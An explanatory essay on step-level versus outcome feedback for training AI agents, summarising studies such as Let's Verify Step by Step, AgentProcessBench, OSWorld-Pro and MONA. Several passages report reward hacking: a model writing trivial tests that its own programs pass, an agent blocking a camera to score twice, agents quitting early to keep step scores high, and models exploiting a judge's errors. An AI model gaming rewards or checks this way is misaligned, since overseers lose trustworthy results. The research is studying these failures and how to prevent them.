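Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared feedback on each step with feedback on final answers at OpenAI, using difficult mathematics problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and the researchers trained a model to predict these labels. The model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, as in the *p*^*n* formula. For each test problem, another model wrote many solutions and the scoring model picked one. Its choice was right 78.2% of the time, more often than that of a model trained on final answers. On recent science and mathematics exams, the model trained on steps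 chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers.

Step feedback penalises solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, whereas a check of the final answer would pass them. The two scoring models were trained on different data, but a smaller comparison on the same data also favoured step feedback. The study tested only whether step feedback helps to choose among finished solutions, not whether it trains a better problem-solver. Earlier work on primary-school mathematics had found little difference in final performance between the two kinds of feedback.

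Despite this result, developers still rely heavily on outcome rewards, which are simple to apply wherever a program can check the answer. Recent theory is also more favourable to outcome rewards than earlier theory was. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that the extra data needed to learn from outcomes grows only as a power of task length, which is far slower than if it multiplied with every added step. In one of their bounds, a task with ten times as many steps needs at most about 1,000 times as much data, other things being equal.

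The proof assumes that the data already cover the situations a good agent would meet. Long tasks tend to break this assumption, because an agent that never gets past the halfway point collects no experience of the second half. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) analysed an agent that learns from its own attempts. If it earns a reward only by solving all of *n* dependent subproblems, and solves each with probability *p*, the number of attempts it needs in order to learn is proportional to 1/*p*^*n*. At *p* = 0.8, one attempt in nine succeeds with ten subproblems, one in 87 with 20, and one in 70,000 with 50.

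Their remedy is partial credit. The agent earns some reward for each intermediate result it shares with a reference solution, and full reward for the right final answer by any route, so it gains nothing by collecting intermediate results instead of finishing. On some extremely hard mathematics problems, training with partial credit made progress where training on final answers made none. But this method requires a reference solution, which open research questions don't have.

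Outcomes also arrive later. An agent working on one task at a time gets 288 results a day from five-minute tasks and 52 a year from week-long ones. Running many copies at once produces more results but doesn't make any of them arrive sooner. By the time a trial in patients tests a drug target, the model that helped choose it will be long out of date. Throughout their survey, Chen and colleagues found that researchers respond to these problems by creating step-by-step signals for both training and testing. They warn that if the two rest on the same assumptions about progress, a test could approve an agent for the same mistake that training rewarded.

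### Who can tell a good step?

Feedback on an agent's steps is only as good as the judge giving it. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people labelled each step that agents took in 305 long computer tasks, such as moving data between several programs. Labelling one task took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours. The best AI judge labelled a task for about 80 cents. The table compares the AI judge's labels with people's on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

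| Question about a step | People | Best AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent pursuing? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Was that subgoal possible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The AI judge was nearly as good as people at recognising completed work, but much worse at recognising progress or a dead end. People found these questions harder too. For example, a step that adds a feature but also a bug could reasonably be judged either way. In research, these judgements matter most, because a supervisor needs to know long before the end whether an approach is likely to work.

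Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, found that AI judges were biased towards approval and often mistook harmless exploration for error. They also found that average step scores can mislead. The weakest of five agents had a fairly high share of correct steps because it gave up early on hard tasks, before its mistakes could accumulate, so rewarding that average could teach an agent to give up. Step scores still helped to choose the best of several attempts when the researchers combined them with a judgement of the outcome. Training directly on a step judge's scores is riskier, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's errors without reasoning any better, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns.

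### Training on approval of each step

An agent trained on final results has an incentive to prepare for a later reward in ways its developers would reject. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose removing that incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods value an action differently:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

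MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or a model, estimates how useful an action will be for the rest of the task without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer, because training never passes a later reward back to an earlier step.

In one experiment, a language model wrote programs in two steps. First it wrote tests based on a description of the problem, and earned a reward if they were correct, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. Then it wrote the program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. Its rewards rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA used the same reward rules, but success in the second step could not reinforce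 writing easy tests in the first. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

This was a small demonstration with two steps and a model instructed to begin as a bad programmer. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers. And the approval must not depend on how the rest of the task turns out. When the researchers made it depend on that in a separate experiment on loan applications, the agent went back to cheating across steps.

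The drawback is that an agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. In a famous game of Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, which they thought had limited potential for harm, and preferred closer monitoring. The incidents of 2026 make that judgement look less secure.

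An imperfect overseer could increase the loss of ability. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a simple game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original data, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time. MONA with a perfect overseer eliminated the cheating, and the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. In Heath's best run with an overseer trained from examples, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may just have had too little practice.

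Oversight of longer tasks depends heavily on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing the largest piece of work that the overseer can judge accurately. In software, that might be one code change and its tests. In drug development, it might be the plan for a stage, but the overseer would have to judge a drug target years before anyone knew whether it was right. An agent trained this way would learn to propose targets that experts find convincing, including wrong ones. Experts could learn from failed trials and judge later proposals differently, but this would bring back some of the dependence on results that MONA is meant to remove.
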